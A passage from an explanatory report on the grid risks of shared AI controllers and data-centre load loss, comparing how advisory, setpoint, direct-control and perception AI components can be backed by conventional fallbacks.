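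Grid frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above nominal until operators switched off voltage-support equipment. Neither reached a dangerous level, but NERC is concerned that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large generators and not for the sudden loss of so much demand. It traced the event to protective equipment and backup supplies, not to a trained model. The protection at each data centre worked as designed, but the combined effect disturbed the grid.

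Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, reports a larger loss two years later, when data centres shed 3 GW within seconds from the grid that PJM operates in the eastern United States. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, places the loss in Virginia. The event shows how large a simultaneous disconnection can be. Although many data centres exist to run AI, it is not evidence of a fault in a trained controller.

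A 2016 solar outage in California is a closer parallel to many sites sharing one model. That August, the Blue Cut wildfire caused faults on transmission lines, and about 1,200 MW of solar generation dropped out. About 700 MW of this was lost because inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, misread the brief distortion from the faults as a fall in frequency. The inverters ran conventional software, but they made the same error at once because they used the same kind of measurement.

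A shared cloud model could have a similar effect. Suppose one model controls cooling in 10,000 buildings that each draw 100 kW for it. If the model fails and all of them revert to rules that use 15 percent more, demand rises by 150 MW. If the model had been holding all the chillers off during an evening peak, the simultaneous restart would add 1,000 MW. If each building instead waits a random time of up to 30 minutes before restarting, demand rises by about 33 MW a minute. A building can tolerate that delay, but a server room with a process safety time of 12 minutes needs a shorter one or its own reserve of cold water.

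Grid operators also need to know how the sites will behave. NERC assessed about 33,000 MW of data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how 77 percent of it would respond to a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each proposed rules for such loads in November 2026. Owners who connect many sites to one model should tell their grid operator what the sites will do when the model becomes unavailable, and should test the change on a few sites before relying on it at all of them.

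Trained models drove the robotaxis that stopped in large numbers in San Francisco and Wuhan, but the reported trigger in San Francisco was a blackout and, if the Chinese press account is right, the trigger in Wuhan was a lost data link.

### Four kinds of AI component

The strength of the case depends on the AI component's position in the control system.

| AI component | Separation it needs | Main cost | Weakest premise |
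|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory model | Raw readings and alarms that work without it, and operators who can choose setpoints themselves | Regular practice for operators | The fallback stays ready, because the fallback is a person |
| Setpoint optimiser | Expiring setpoints, limits outside the model, and a rule-based program in standby | More energy while the rules run, and spare capacity at all times | The simpler controller is good enough, once the plant has grown |
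| Direct controller | A fallback that is already running on its own hardware, an arbiter that predicts the effect of each command, and independent trips | A second computer, a tested model of the plant, and a narrower operating range | The switch is reliable enough, because handovers are fast and can do harm |
| Perception system | Separate sensors, simple obstacle detection, and a second way to reach a safe place | Duplicate sensors, false braking, and limits on where the system operates | The simpler controller is good enough, because no conventional program can replace the model |

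For an advisory model, the separation costs so little that an owner has no good reason to omit it. For a setpoint optimiser, it is worth having in any plant where the model is worth having. In the example above, the monthly runs cost about 3 percent of the savings. In a small building whose cooling uses 200 MWh a year, however, the model would save about $3,000 a year, which might not cover an engineer's time for testing the fallback. CISA advises owners to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before they choose AI, and a building of that size could keep its rules.

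A direct controller needs the most engineering. It is worth the expense where the model does something better than the fallback and the fallback can still hold the process safely, as in the microgrid. If the two perform almost equally, the owner can use the conventional controller alone and save the cost of the model, the arbiter and the tests. If the fallback can't hold the process, the arbiter has nothing safe to switch to, so the owner should improve the fallback before giving the model authority.

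Perception systems cannot yet be separated to the same standard. Simple obstacle detection is still worth including because it can prevent a crash or make it less severe when the main model fails. But an operator who relies on it should limit the car to speeds and routes it can handle without the main model, even though a competitor with a less cautious design may drive faster and further.
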